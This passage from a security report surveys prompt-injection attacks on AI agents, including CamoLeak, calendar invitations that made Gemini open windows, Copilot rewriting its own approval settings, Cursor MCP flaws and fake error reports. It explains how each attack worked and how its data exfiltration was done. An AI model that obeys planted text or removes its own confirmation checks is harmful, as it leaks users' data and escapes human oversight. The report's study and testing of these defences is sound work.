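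Read-only access is more practical for them. Willison points out that it would have blocked this attack because the agent could not have written the tokens into the ticket. Supabase still considers injection the main danger in read-only mode, presumably because the agent may have another tool that can send data out.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes an attack on GitHub's own Copilot Chat assistant. Like Invariant Labs' attack, it began with instructions planted on GitHub, but it sent the data out by a different route. The instructions were in a pull request, inside a comment that GitHub hides from readers. When another user asked Copilot Chat to explain the pull request, the assistant followed the instructions and used that user's access to private repositories.

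The attack sent data out through images, as EchoLeak did. GitHub blocked images from outside sites unless they came through Camo, its image proxy, which accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed. Copilot could not sign a new address containing stolen text, so the researcher prepared a signed address for each letter and symbol and had Copilot spell out the text as a row of invisible images. He could then read the text from the order in which the image requests reached his server. In his tests, he obtained the description of an unpatched vulnerability from a private project.

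Legit Security gives the Copilot Chat flaw a CVSS score of 9.6. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) classifies it as an incident, but the evidence comes from the researcher's own tests. GitHub fixed the flaw by 14 August 2025 by turning off images in Copilot Chat. It could not simply stop agents from opening pull requests through its MCP server, because many developers connect an agent to GitHub for that purpose.

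### What GitHub added

GitHub has since added several protections to the server. They differ greatly in whether they would have stopped Invariant Labs' attack.

| Measure | Effect on the May 2025 attack | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Secret scanning of tool calls (August 2025) | None, since a salary is not a credential | Private data other than credentials |
| Removal of hidden text (December 2025) | None, since the instructions were visible | Visible instructions |
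| Lockdown mode (December 2025, optional) | Would probably block it | The agent can't read outsiders' bug reports |
| Tools filtered by token permissions (January 2026) | Would block it only with a narrow token | Tokens with broad access |
| Labels on data (2026) | Would block it if the client enforces them | Clients that ignore the labels |

Secret scanning checks tool calls involving public repositories for credentials such as passwords and keys, and blocks any call that contains them. When GitHub introduced the feature, it warned that scanning would not stop leaks of other data. According to GitHub's documentation, the feature now also covers private repositories with GitHub's Advanced Security product, and users can often override a block.

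Lockdown mode hides text in public repositories from the agent if its author lacks push access (permission to change the code directly), so maintainers can't use it when they want an agent to sort bug reports from the public. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) also found it unsuitable for reading other people's projects. The server returned an error even for an issue whose author probably had push access, apparently because the tester's token couldn't look up the author's permissions.

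GitHub's December announcement (2025) lists the tools that lockdown mode covers, including those that read a single issue or its comments, but omits the one that lists a repository's issues. Testers should check whether an outsider's text can still reach the agent through that tool.

The same release lets users choose exactly which tools to load. Someone who only wants a summary of open issues can leave out every tool that writes to GitHub, and the agent then can't open a pull request. The automatic filtering that GitHub (2026) added in January is more convenient, but it only removes tools that the token doesn't permit, so it removes none if the token has full access.

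### One repository, or a label on every result

Invariant Labs proposes a rule that an agent may use only one repository per session. Its software, Guardrails, enforces this by comparing the repository in each call with those in earlier calls. Under this rule, the agent could not have opened a private repository after reading the Pac-Man issues. The rule is easy to understand and enforce, but it prevents legitimate work such as updating a library and the app that depends on it. It also applies only to the calls specified in it, so an agent that can read files on the user's computer could still copy them into the one permitted repository.

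Tracking where data came from lets an agent do more. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies this approach to the same attack. The issue enters the context labeled "public" and "untrusted", and the private file enters labeled "private". Once both are in the context, the harness treats everything the agent produces as untrusted and private. Before each call, software outside the model checks the labels and either blocks a post to a public repository or asks the user about it. An agent that reads only public repositories, or works only within private ones, can finish without interruption.

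The method has to be conservative because the harness can't detect which part of the context influenced a sentence. If an agent reads a private design document and then fixes a public bug, the fix counts as private even if it reveals nothing from the document. Users would therefore have to approve some harmless actions.

It also needs support from the client, the application that connects to the server. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the documentation for the labelling code in GitHub's server, says that the code only defines the labels and that enforcement happens elsewhere. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, has experimental enforcement, which users must switch on and which covers only some of the GitHub tools. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* says that GitHub's separate system for automated agents tracks private data but does not yet stop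 leaks between repositories. In the meantime, administrators can limit those agents to named repositories.

Microsoft argues that users become less vigilant when they must constantly approve requests, and Supabase expects the same fatigue. Even a vigilant user could miss a leak, because a pull request in the user's own project looks routine, and a dialog that shows its text may not show that the text came from a private file. An attentive user could still have stopped Invariant Labs' attack by asking why a task about a public game required private repositories. Approvals would work better with data tracking, since the software could request them only when private data was about to reach new readers, and could name the source.

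### Testing tools together

Each tool would have passed a test on its own. The issue-listing tool returned the issues' text accurately, the file reader opened only files the token covered, and the pull request appeared where the agent had requested it. A permissions test would also have passed. Tests of single tools cannot check whether private data stays out of public places, because that depends on the order of the calls and what the agent carries between them.

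A product test has to run the tools together and track where the data goes. The tester would set up a public and a private repository on a throwaway account and put invented facts in the private one, such as a project name, a salary and a fake key. A second account would post an issue with injected instructions in the public repository, and the tester would ask the agent to look at the open issues. The tester would then search everything the second account can see for the invented facts, including reworded or encoded versions. The facts need to include more than credentials, because secret scanning might catch the key but miss the salary.

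Some runs should use "Always Allow", as many users do. Others should include useful issues from strangers and tasks that need two repositories, to measure how much legitimate work the protections block. Testers can run much of this in a simulation, such as the one in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which reproduces GitHub's issues, files and pull requests behind an MCP interface.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MCPHunt*, tracked data in this way without an attacker. They planted fake credentials, gave five models ordinary tasks across eight MCP servers, and searched later tool calls for those credentials. In tasks that didn't require the credentials, such as writing a summary or a script, the agent still passed them on in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs, depending on the model. These figures aren't estimates of theft, because many of the copies went only to other files or databases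 in the test workspace. For GPT-5.4, the rate ranged from 0% to 74.4% depending on the path between tools, so a product that passes on one path may fail badly on another.

Developers can also look for dangerous paths before running a model. In July 2025, Invariant Labs (2025) released a preview of a scanner that marks which tools supply each part of the trifecta and then searches for sequences that connect them. A theft needs only the trifecta's three parts. Two of the GitHub server's tool groups contain 27 tools in total, so there are at most 27^3 = 19,683 ways to assign tools to those parts, which a computer can check almost instantly. Invariant Labs argues instead that a thorough check must consider every possible combination of tools, which would mean 2^27, or about 134 million, for these two groups.

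Such a scan can't predict whether a model will follow the injected text, and it would flag almost any agent that reads and writes on GitHub. It is most useful for finding overlooked ways that data can leak. When GitHub introduced secret scanning, it also added tools for gists, snippets that users can share outside any repository. A rule that compares repository names might miss a leak through a gist, so vendors should repeat both the scan and the product test whenever they add tools.

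No one was clearly responsible for testing the whole combination. GitHub built the server, Anthropic built the model and the chat application, and the user chose the token and the approval setting. Each could think their own part worked. Invariant Labs says GitHub alone could not fix the problem, which is true of agents that combine servers from several suppliers. In those cases, the client's maker is best placed to run the test, because only the client handles all the calls.

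The claim seems too strong for this attack. The public issue, the private files and the pull request all passed through GitHub's server, and GitHub knows which repositories are public. It could have tested that sequence with two accounts, and made the server block writes to a public repository after reading a private one in the same session. GitHub does not appear to have said whether it ran such a test before release.

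## Calendar invitations that make Gemini act (2025)

The attackers in the Copilot and GitHub demonstrations sought private data. Injected text can also make an agent take actions, such as deleting an appointment or opening a window. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) did both by sending calendar invitations to users of Gemini, Google's assistant, which can control phone apps and smart-home devices. They ran every experiment on their own accounts and in their own homes.

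### From an invitation to an open window

Gemini's main model, the orchestrator, plans the work and passes parts of it to specialised agents for the calendar, email, the phone and home devices. An attack on the windows goes like this:

1. The attacker sends the victim a meeting invitation with instructions in its title. If the victim's calendar accepts invitations from everyone, the event appears without the victim accepting it.
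2. The victim asks Gemini about the week's meetings.
3. The calendar agent fetches the events and passes their titles to the orchestrator, so the attacker's instructions enter its context.
4. Gemini lists the meetings. The instructions tell it to wait for the victim's next reply, so nothing else happens yet.
5. The victim says "thanks", and Gemini has the home agent open the windows.

The attacker needs only the victim's email address. Google lets users restrict automatic invitations to known senders, but Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting. The restriction also wouldn't stop a coworker or a former partner, who might have more reason than a stranger to spy on the victim.

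Criminals already use calendar invitations to attack people. In *Quarantined, but still on your calendar*, Zorz (2026) reports that email security providers have warned of a sharp escalation in these attacks. As the title indicates, an event can stay on the calendar after a filter quarantines the email that carried it.

It's unclear how reliably the attack on Gemini worked. Nassi and colleagues give no success rates, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis, notes that a calendar query isn't guaranteed to activate the injected instructions.

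### Why the attack waited for a reply

Google had tried to prevent one agent from triggering another by letting only the orchestrator start agents and by keeping each agent's context private. But the calendar agent has to report event titles, so the attacker's text in those titles still reached the orchestrator.

After reading untrusted text, Gemini also refused to use certain sensitive tools for the rest of the turn. A turn is one user message and the work Gemini does in response. In November 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger discovered that this restriction ended with the turn, as he explains in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*. He sent an email with instructions for Gemini to carry out at the user's next request. When that request came, Gemini searched the user's files and displayed a document the user hadn't asked for.

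The attacker's text was still in the context, but the latest message now came from the user, and Gemini treated the action as something the user wanted. Rehberger calls this delayed tool invocation. He reported it to Google that November and warned that the impact would be high if Gemini gained tools that could write or post content.

In December 2024 he reported that the same trick could put false information into Gemini's long-term memory. According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Google rated the likelihood and impact as low. Google's reasons, quoted in Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*, were that an attacker had to trick the user into summarising a malicious document and that Gemini's memory had only a limited effect on a session.

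Neither reason applies to the invitation attack. The victim only has to ask Gemini about their day, which many people do every morning, and opening the windows in someone's home is not a limited effect. Google had known about delayed triggering for 15 months when Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks in February 2025.

### Fourteen scenarios and their scores

Nassi and colleagues list 14 scenarios and describe their own experiments for 11 of them:

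- Gemini insulted the user or recommended a crowdfunding project.
- It deleted a random event from the calendar. The researchers also made it add events.
- It opened the windows, turned on the boiler and switched on the lights in an apartment.
- On Android, it opened a web page that started a download and revealed the user's approximate location, and it joined a Zoom call that streamed the user's video.
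- It sent the titles of six meetings, and in another test the subject of an email, to an outside server.

The other three are phishing, a worm that spreads by email, and disinformation planted in Gemini's memory. The researchers argue that phishing and the worm would work the same way, and they cite Rehberger's work for the memory attack.

"Invitation Is All You Need" scores each scenario with a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. Impact is the worst of four ratings, for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage. Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. As the paper describes it, a typical attack scores 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge of the target, 3 for preparation time and 2 for user interaction. The average is 15/6 = 2.5, and anything from 2.4 up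 counts as "very likely". A matrix combines impact and likelihood into a risk level.

The paper rates 73% of the threats as high to critical risk, but its text lists 10 of 14, or 71%. The higher figure may come from counting video streaming twice, since the researchers triggered it both by invitation and by email. That would make 11 of 15, or 73%.

With the countermeasures the researchers propose, no threats are rated high or critical, six are medium, and eight are low or very low. They didn't measure Google's mitigations, so the paper gives no before-and-after figure for the actual product.

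The improvement also depends on a narrow margin. The researchers assume that an attacker facing all their defences would need AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. On that assumption, the average likelihood drops to about 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which "unlikely" becomes "moderately likely". If the attack were one point easier on any factor, the average would be 1.33 and all six medium threats would return to high. The scores are useful for ranking the outcomes, with video streaming well above a deleted appointment, but they are weak evidence that the proposed defences would be enough.

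### Google's defences

Google asked for 90 days to prepare mitigations. In June 2025 it published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy*, which describes five layers of protection in addition to training the model to resist attacks.

| Layer | What it does | Use against an unrequested action |
|---|---|---|
| Content classifiers | Filter out text that looks like injected instructions | Prevent the action if they recognise the text |
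| Security thought reinforcement | Reminds the model to do only the user's task | A written instruction, which the model may not follow |
| Link and image controls | Remove outside images and suspicious links | None against a command to a home device |
| User confirmation | Asks the user before risky operations, such as deleting an event | Prevents the action if the user refuses |
| Notifications | Tell the user that Gemini has blocked an attack | None, though they may make users more careful |

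Nassi and colleagues write that these layers were either ineffective or not yet deployed when they ran their experiments. In a reply printed in their paper, Google says it has since extended confirmation to potentially risky operations that involve Workspace data, several applications or device control. Google also calls the demonstrated scenarios "theoretical", although the attacks worked on its live product.

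According to *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), Google now also has rules on which tools Gemini may use one after another. A central policy engine applies these rules along with the confirmation and link rules, so Google can respond to a new attack by changing a setting, without waiting to retrain a model.

### Two later attacks on Gemini

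Google said it had confirmed its fixes by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. Less than two months later, on 17 August 2025, the security firm SafeBreach, where Yair works, reported a way around the fixes. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes attacks that start with a message on WhatsApp, Slack, SMS or a similar service. The message enters Gemini's context when the user asks it to read out new notifications.

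The old delayed triggers failed in every attempt, but Gemini still acted if it had asked the user a question and the user had answered "yes". SafeBreach exploited this by having Gemini ask two questions at once. The user noticed only one of them, so their "yes" also authorised an action they didn't know about.

In SafeBreach's demonstrations, Gemini again opened windows and started a Zoom stream. Unlike the invitation attack, these demonstrations also made Gemini save false information to long-term memory and set up a daily task to read the user's recent messages. These changes last beyond the conversation, so a single "yes" could affect the user for weeks if it goes unnoticed.

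Google confirmed in November 2025 that an improved content classifier blocked the attacks. The classifier doesn't change what counts as consent. Unless Google has also changed that, an attacker who gets new wording past the classifier might be able to use the same weakness again.

In January 2026, the security firm Miggo reported another attack that used calendar invitations. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an event with instructions for Gemini in its description field. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini summarised the day's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new event and gave the user a harmless answer. In many company calendars, the attacker could read the new event.

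Miggo told BleepingComputer that the attack worked despite changes Google made after the invitation study, according to Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026). Google has since added protections against the attack. Both cases were demonstrations, and neither SafeBreach nor Miggo reports any harm to users.

### Acting without sending anything out

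In attacks such as EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, a vendor can protect the data by blocking the images or web requests that carry it out. This defense doesn't stop a command to open a window, because the command contains no private data and goes to a device the user chose to connect. An attacker who wants an action needs only a way to put text into the context and an agent with a useful tool.

Miggo's attack stole data through an ordinary calendar action, so a filter on links and images would have had nothing to remove. A vendor could block the attack by stopping Gemini from creating events that other people can see, but many users want an assistant to create such events.

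The most reliable protection is to disconnect tools that the user doesn't need. Someone who never uses Gemini to control their windows loses nothing by disconnecting them from it, and injected text can then no longer open them. For tools that people do use, user confirmation is the main protection, because the classifier can miss an attack and the model can fail to resist it.

### When confirmation works

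Most people who had just asked about their meetings would be puzzled to see a request to confirm opening the bedroom window, and would probably refuse. Confirmation works best in cases like this, where the action is clearly described and unrelated to what the user is doing.

Miggo's attack would be harder to catch. Users often create events while discussing their schedule, so many would approve a dialog that reads only "Create event?" The dialog would have to show the new event's description and who can see it. Even then, someone in a hurry might see their own meetings listed and notice nothing wrong.

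The harness should also write the confirmation itself, using the details of the tool call. SafeBreach inferred that Google's check compared the user's last message with Gemini's last output. The attacker controlled that output, so they could influence what the user seemed to have agreed to. A button labelled with the actual action would avoid this problem on a screen. A driver can't safely read a screen, so a voice assistant should either read out a fixed description of the action and accept only a reply to that description, or delay the action until the user has stopped driving.

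Rehberger recommends requiring confirmation for every sensitive tool once untrusted text has entered the context. This would have closed the gap that delayed triggering exploited, because the protection would last as long as the attacker's text stayed in the context. But an assistant that reads email and calendars handles untrusted text in almost every session. If it asks for confirmation before each change to a lamp or an appointment, users will soon approve without reading, unlike the simulated user in Wang, Alam and colleagues' tests.

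Nassi and colleagues suggest a way to ask the user less often. The harness would run each request twice, once with the outside content and once without it, and ask only if the resulting actions differ. It would ask, for example, if Gemini opened a window only when the stranger's event was present. The method roughly doubles the computation, and legitimate requests can also trigger a question. For example, "Add the meeting from this email to my calendar" can't produce the same action without the email.

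A simpler rule would be to skip the dialog when the user's own words specify the action. If the user says "Turn on the kitchen light", Gemini can do it without asking, whatever the calendar contains. A bare "yes" or "thanks" should never trigger a sensitive tool unless it answers a question written by the harness.

For minor actions, an undo button may be better than another confirmation dialog. Nassi and colleagues recommend telling users about every completed action and letting them reverse it. This would work for a deleted appointment or a change to the lights, but not for video that an attacker has already watched.

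### Testing every field against every tool

To test a product for these attacks, a tester needs a throwaway account with every available tool connected, and simulated home devices that record the commands they receive. The tester then follows these steps:

1. List every field that a stranger can write to. For a calendar event this includes the title, description, location and organiser's name. Email subjects, shared file names and message notifications belong on the list too.
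2. From a second account, plant text in one field that asks for a harmless but recognisable action by one tool, such as switching on a particular lamp.
3. Ask an ordinary question that makes the agent read the field, then continue for several turns with replies like "thanks", "yes" and an unrelated request.
4. Compare the log of tool calls with what the user asked for. Record attempted calls separately from completed ones, since a confirmation dialog may have stopped an action that the model tried to take.

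Half of the planted texts should ask for the action immediately, and half should tie it to a later reply. Ten fields, eight tools and two timings make 160 combinations, and a script can run each one with several wordings. The tester should also run the conversations without planted text, and include requests that do call for action on an email or event, to check that the assistant is still useful with the defences in place.

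Gemini would have passed a test that ended with its first answer, because the old restriction would have held, but one more message would have shown the problem.

The confirmation step needs a separate test. The tester can replace the model with a script that asks a harmless question and then calls a sensitive tool when the user says "yes". The harness should show its own dialog every time, naming the real action. To learn whether people read the dialogs, the vendor has to watch real users handle a day of routine approvals that includes an action they didn't request.

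Google did test Gemini against injection. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini to find weaknesses, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes running adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions. Such tests can measure how often Gemini follows planted text, but not what happens when a particular user has connected their windows to it. Google does not appear to have said whether it tried invitations against home devices before February 2025. Rehberger had already shown the company how delayed triggering worked, so the gap more likely arose because Google gave the problem low priority and didn't reconsider when Gemini gained more powerful tools.

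Google has since extended its testing to more of the product. Gavish describes simulated attacks on several Workspace apps, including Gmail and Docs, run with each new defence on and then off to measure its effect. He doesn't say whether the simulations include home devices or continue into later turns of a conversation.

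## Coding assistants hijacked through repository files and settings

In the Gemini demonstrations, injected text could only trigger the tools the user had connected. A coding assistant usually has a shell, so it can run almost any command the developer could. It also reads a lot of text written by strangers, including source code, setup notes and bug reports. The harness normally requires the developer's approval before running a command, but the settings that control approval are often stored in ordinary files, some of them in the project folder. If the assistant can edit those files, an attacker can have it remove the approval step and then run the command.

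### Copilot could switch off its own approvals

Johann Rehberger, who had earlier found the delayed triggers in Gemini, reported a flaw of this kind in GitHub Copilot to Microsoft on 29 June 2025. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes his demonstration in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor.

1. The attacker plants instructions in a source file, a web page or a GitHub issue, and the developer asks Copilot to work with it.
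2. Copilot follows the instructions and adds a line to the project's settings file. It could write files in the project without approval, and its edits went straight to disk.
3. The new line turns on an option that removes every confirmation. The option was experimental, but the normal release of VS Code included it.
4. Copilot runs the attacker's command, and the developer sees no dialog.

Rehberger used this to open the calculator, a common harmless way to prove that an attack can run code, and then to download malware that connected the machine to a server that could control it remotely. He also got it to work with invisible instructions, though less reliably, because models often refused to follow them.

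MITRE's official record, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), dates from 12 August, gives a CVSS score of 7.8 and lists no known exploitation. It names only Visual Studio 2022 before version 17.14.12 as affected, although Rehberger demonstrated the flaw in VS Code. He reports that Microsoft's August updates fixed it.

Rehberger also told Microsoft about other files that Copilot could write to with similar results, including files that define tasks for the editor to run and files that list MCP servers. Developers often use several agents in one project, so one agent could also loosen another's permissions. Rehberger would prefer that agents change files only after a person approves the edit. That would slow down an agent that edits dozens of files per task. A vendor could require approval only for files that affect permissions or start programs, but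 it would then need a complete list of those files.

### Two ways around Cursor's approvals

Cursor had two flaws in its MCP settings in the same summer. An entry for an MCP server can include the command that starts the server on the developer's machine, so anyone who can write an entry can run a program there.

*When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes the first flaw, CVE-2025-54135, which Aim Labs found. In the demonstration, an attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel. When a developer who has connected Slack to Cursor asks for a summary of recent messages, the attacker's message causes the agent to propose a new MCP entry. Cursor saved proposed edits to disk before the developer accepted them and immediately started any new server, so the command in the entry ran even if the developer rejected the edit.

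The official record, MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), describes a different gap. The agent needed approval to edit an existing dotfile (a file whose name begins with a dot, usually for settings), but not to create one. A project without an MCP file was therefore open to attack. Both accounts may be right, since Abu describes the settings file in the user's home folder and the record describes the one in the project. The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.6. Aim Labs reported it on 7 July 2025, and Cursor merged a patch the next day. Abu says the fix is in version 1.3, while the record lists 1.3.9.

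An attacker could exploit the second flaw, CVE-2025-54136, without fooling a model. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, explain that Cursor asked the developer to approve each MCP entry once and tied that approval only to the entry's name. An attacker who could write to a shared repository could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor would run the new command every time the colleague opened the project. The researchers, from the security firm Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now requires new approval.

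GCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) lists two severity scores for this flaw, 7.2 from the issuer of the record and 8.8 from the US National Vulnerability Database. They differ only in whether the attacker needs high or low privileges. If every engineer at a company can write to the shared repository, the higher score seems more accurate. According to Tenable, attackers had not exploited either Cursor flaw before disclosure.

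Cursor's separate command-line tool had a simpler version of the problem, in which it ran the MCP commands in a downloaded project without asking for approval, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64109* (2025). The fix came in a version dated 17 September, seven weeks after the editor's fix.

### Agents that run on public issues

Many projects run coding agents automatically, for example to label new bug reports or find duplicates. The job starts when someone opens an issue, which anyone can do in a public repository. Nobody is present to approve tool calls, so the harness approves some or all of them in advance. The machine running the agent also often holds secrets, such as a token that can change the repository.

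At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security demonstrated attacks on Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that he ran each agent against its vendor's own repository with default settings, so the vendors could not blame a customer's configuration. He planted the text in a GitHub issue each time.

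Detailed notes on the talk, titled *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, describe three successive attacks on Claude Code. After Anthropic fixed each one, Meged found another.

- **Git commands.** The harness permitted a few of these and ran 23 checks for suspicious shell syntax. But one Git option takes the name of a program and starts it. The checks found no suspicious symbols, and Git ran the attacker's program. Anthropic then removed most shell access.
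- **Read-only commands.** Claude Code approved more than 40 of these automatically. A second list confined such commands to the project folder, but some were missing from it, so the agent could use them to read secrets elsewhere on the machine. A reporting option then published the results. Anthropic closed that output.
- **Web requests.** The agent could open about 98 sites without permission, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and see how often others download it. Meged set up one repository per character and had the agent fetch them in an order that spelled out a secret, which he read from the download counts.

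The third attack resembles CamoLeak, in which Copilot Chat spelled out private text by requesting one image per letter. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record of the third attack, dates from 23 June and gives it a score of 6.0. Even users who had restricted which tools Claude Code could use were exposed, because the pre-approved sites bypassed that restriction. Claude Code version 2.1.163 fixed the flaw.

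Google had a job that ran Gemini CLI on every new issue and approved every tool call. Google had removed the secrets from the process that ran the agent's commands, but the commands could still read them from the parent process. The harness checked a list of permitted commands when registering them but did not enforce it when they ran. An attacker could have used a token stolen this way to change Gemini CLI itself and so reach everyone who installed it.

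The Gemini CLI flaw has the maximum CVSS score of 10. Witts attributes the score to Google, but the notes attribute it to Meged. The exact mechanism is somewhat uncertain because PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* also mentions code running before the sandbox had started, and the notes don't. Google responded by changing how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when no user is present.

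OpenAI's job for finding duplicate issues ran Codex twice in the same folder. The first run read the issue and classified it. A script checked the classification, and the second run, which had a GitHub token, applied the label. But the first run could write to AGENTS.md, a file that Codex loads as standing instructions. The classification passed the script's check, and the second run followed the attacker's instructions in AGENTS.md. OpenAI split the work into two jobs with separate copies of the repository, made the sandbox read-only and protected AGENTS.md.

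These repairs may not protect other organisations that built similar jobs. Novee found comparable configurations in more than 100 public repositories, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*, and advised companies to limit what their tokens can do. An agent that labels issues, for example, doesn't need a token that can change code.

PointGuard AI found no confirmed widespread exploitation of Novee's findings when they became public. But *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a separate, related flaw in Claude Code's GitHub workflow and reports that attackers had already exploited variants of the misconfigurations it discusses. It was published on 1 June, and four days later Microsoft (2026) also described how the workflow could expose secrets when Claude Code processed untrusted GitHub issues.

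### A clean repository and a fake error report

In two other demonstrations from the summer of 2026, the harmful command looked like part of the job the developer had requested.

0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, asked Claude Code to set up a newly downloaded project. The setup failed with a routine error, and the agent ran the fix given in the project's notes. The fix started a script that fetched a value from a DNS record (part of the internet's directory of domain names) and executed it, which gave the attacker control of the machine. The repository contained no malicious code, and the researchers told SecurityWeek that the agent never saw the DNS record. The attacker could change the value in the record at any time.

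A developer following the same notes by hand might well have run the same command. Review failed as a safeguard because neither the agent, a person nor a scanner would find the attack in the repository. A sandbox without the developer's credentials would limit the damage. Blocking unfamiliar network connections would also help, although setting up a project usually involves downloads.

Tenet Security's "agentjacking" attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites that use Sentry contain a public key for sending reports, which Sentry documents as safe to publish because it can only send data. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, explains how an attacker can use the key to submit a fake error containing a command disguised as Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asks an agent to fix the open errors,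 the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the command, which makes the public key a greater risk than it was when only people read the reports.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports an 85% success rate for fake-report attacks across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The firm describes its tests as controlled, but agents at more than 100 real companies ran its test code, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. Tenet also counts 2,388 organisations with usable keys. These organisations could receive fake reports, but some may have no agent that reads Sentry. The firm sells security for agents, so an independent repeat of the 85% result would be valuable.

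The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June, and Sentry added a content filter. The filter may block known wording, but agents still can't tell a real report from a fake one.

The 85% success rate of Tenet's attack is far above the rates that developers publish for prompt injection. One likely reason is that standard tests plant a task unrelated to the user's request. In Tenet's attack, the user asked for a repair and the planted instructions were presented as one, so a model that has learned to ignore unrelated instructions would be less likely to ignore them.

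### Model faults and harness faults

| Case | Did the model have to follow planted text? | Fault outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's approval setting | Yes | The agent could edit the setting |
| Cursor, new MCP entry | Yes | The command ran without effective approval |
| Cursor, changed MCP entry | No | Approval applied to the name, whatever the command |
| Claude Code on public issues | Yes | Permitted calls could do more than the checks assumed |
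| Gemini CLI on public issues | Yes | Secrets stayed readable, and the command list had no effect at run time |
| Codex on public issues | Yes | One run could write the next run's instructions |
| 0DIN's repository | Yes, as setup notes | No specific faulty check |
| Agentjacking | Yes, as repair advice | Anyone could submit text that looked official |

The Copilot case, the first Cursor case and the Codex case are the clearest examples of an agent changing its own permissions or the instructions of a later run. In Novee's other cases, the permissions did not change but allowed more than the vendor had intended. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Novee, too, placed the weakness in the harnesses.

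If the harness prevents the agent from editing its approval setting, that protection works every time, whichever model the customer chooses. A model that resisted planted text would have prevented seven of the eight cases, but models don't resist it every time. GitHub's Michael Stepankin tested several models against attacks on Copilot Chat. The Stack reports that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted best, though he could still trick it reliably. Current models are much harder to trick, but an attacker can keep opening issues until one works.

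Fixing the harness should therefore come first in the cases where it was at fault. But Anthropic's three rounds of fixes show that closing one route at a time is a weak defense while the agent can still reach the secrets. For agentjacking and 0DIN's repository, better models and a sandbox containing nothing worth stealing would help more.

### Testing whether an agent can widen its permissions

An agent must not be able to take an action without approval that expands what it can do without approval. A tester can check this rule without a model by using a script to make the tool calls.

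1. List every file and setting that affects permissions, starts a program or supplies standing instructions. Recording which files the product opens at startup is safer than relying on memory, and the list should include other agents' files.
2. Have the script try to create, edit, replace and delete each one with every tool. Check the disk before answering any approval dialog, then reject the change and check again.
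3. Approve a harmless tool entry, change its command, and see whether the product asks again.
4. Restart the product and check whether its permissions have grown.

Fifteen files, four operations and three tools make 180 cases, which a computer can run after every update. Creating a missing settings file would have exposed the gap described in Cursor's official record, and checking the disk early would have exposed the one Abu describes.

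For agents that run automatically, the tester should also try every pre-approved command on a marked file outside the project, and try every option that can start another program. If the job has several stages, the tester should compare the files the first stage leaves behind with those the second stage loads.

These are ordinary software security tests. Engineers have long checked whether a program stays within its permitted folder, whether approval still applies after a change, and whether one process can read another's secrets. MITRE classifies the Copilot flaw as command injection, a category that long predates language models. Rehberger writes that such design flaws "should be easily caught during threat modeling", the practice of listing what an attacker could do before building defences.

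It isn't clear which of these tests the vendors ran. Microsoft told Rehberger that it was already tracking the Copilot flaw, but other researchers had also found it, so Microsoft may not have discovered it through its own testing. Anthropic and OpenAI had clearly considered the general danger. Anthropic had written 23 checks, but they looked for suspicious symbols and missed what a permitted Git option could do. OpenAI's Codex sandbox already protected Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, but not AGENTS.md, which needed protection for much the same reason. The lists behind the tests were incomplete, so running the same tests more times would not have helped.

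### Running agents on hostile repositories

The second kind of test needs the real model, because the result depends on whether it follows the planted text. The tester sets up a throwaway machine with dummy credentials that raise an alarm if anyone uses them, and records every command and network connection. The tester plants text in the repositories' code comments, setup notes, issues and tool results, then gives the agent normal work, such as getting the project running or fixing the open errors.

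A run fails if the agent executes a planted command or sends a dummy credential anywhere. The tester should record the two kinds of failure separately, and include clean repositories to check that the agent still runs legitimate setup scripts. Each product needs runs with a developer present and, if it supports them, runs started by a public issue.

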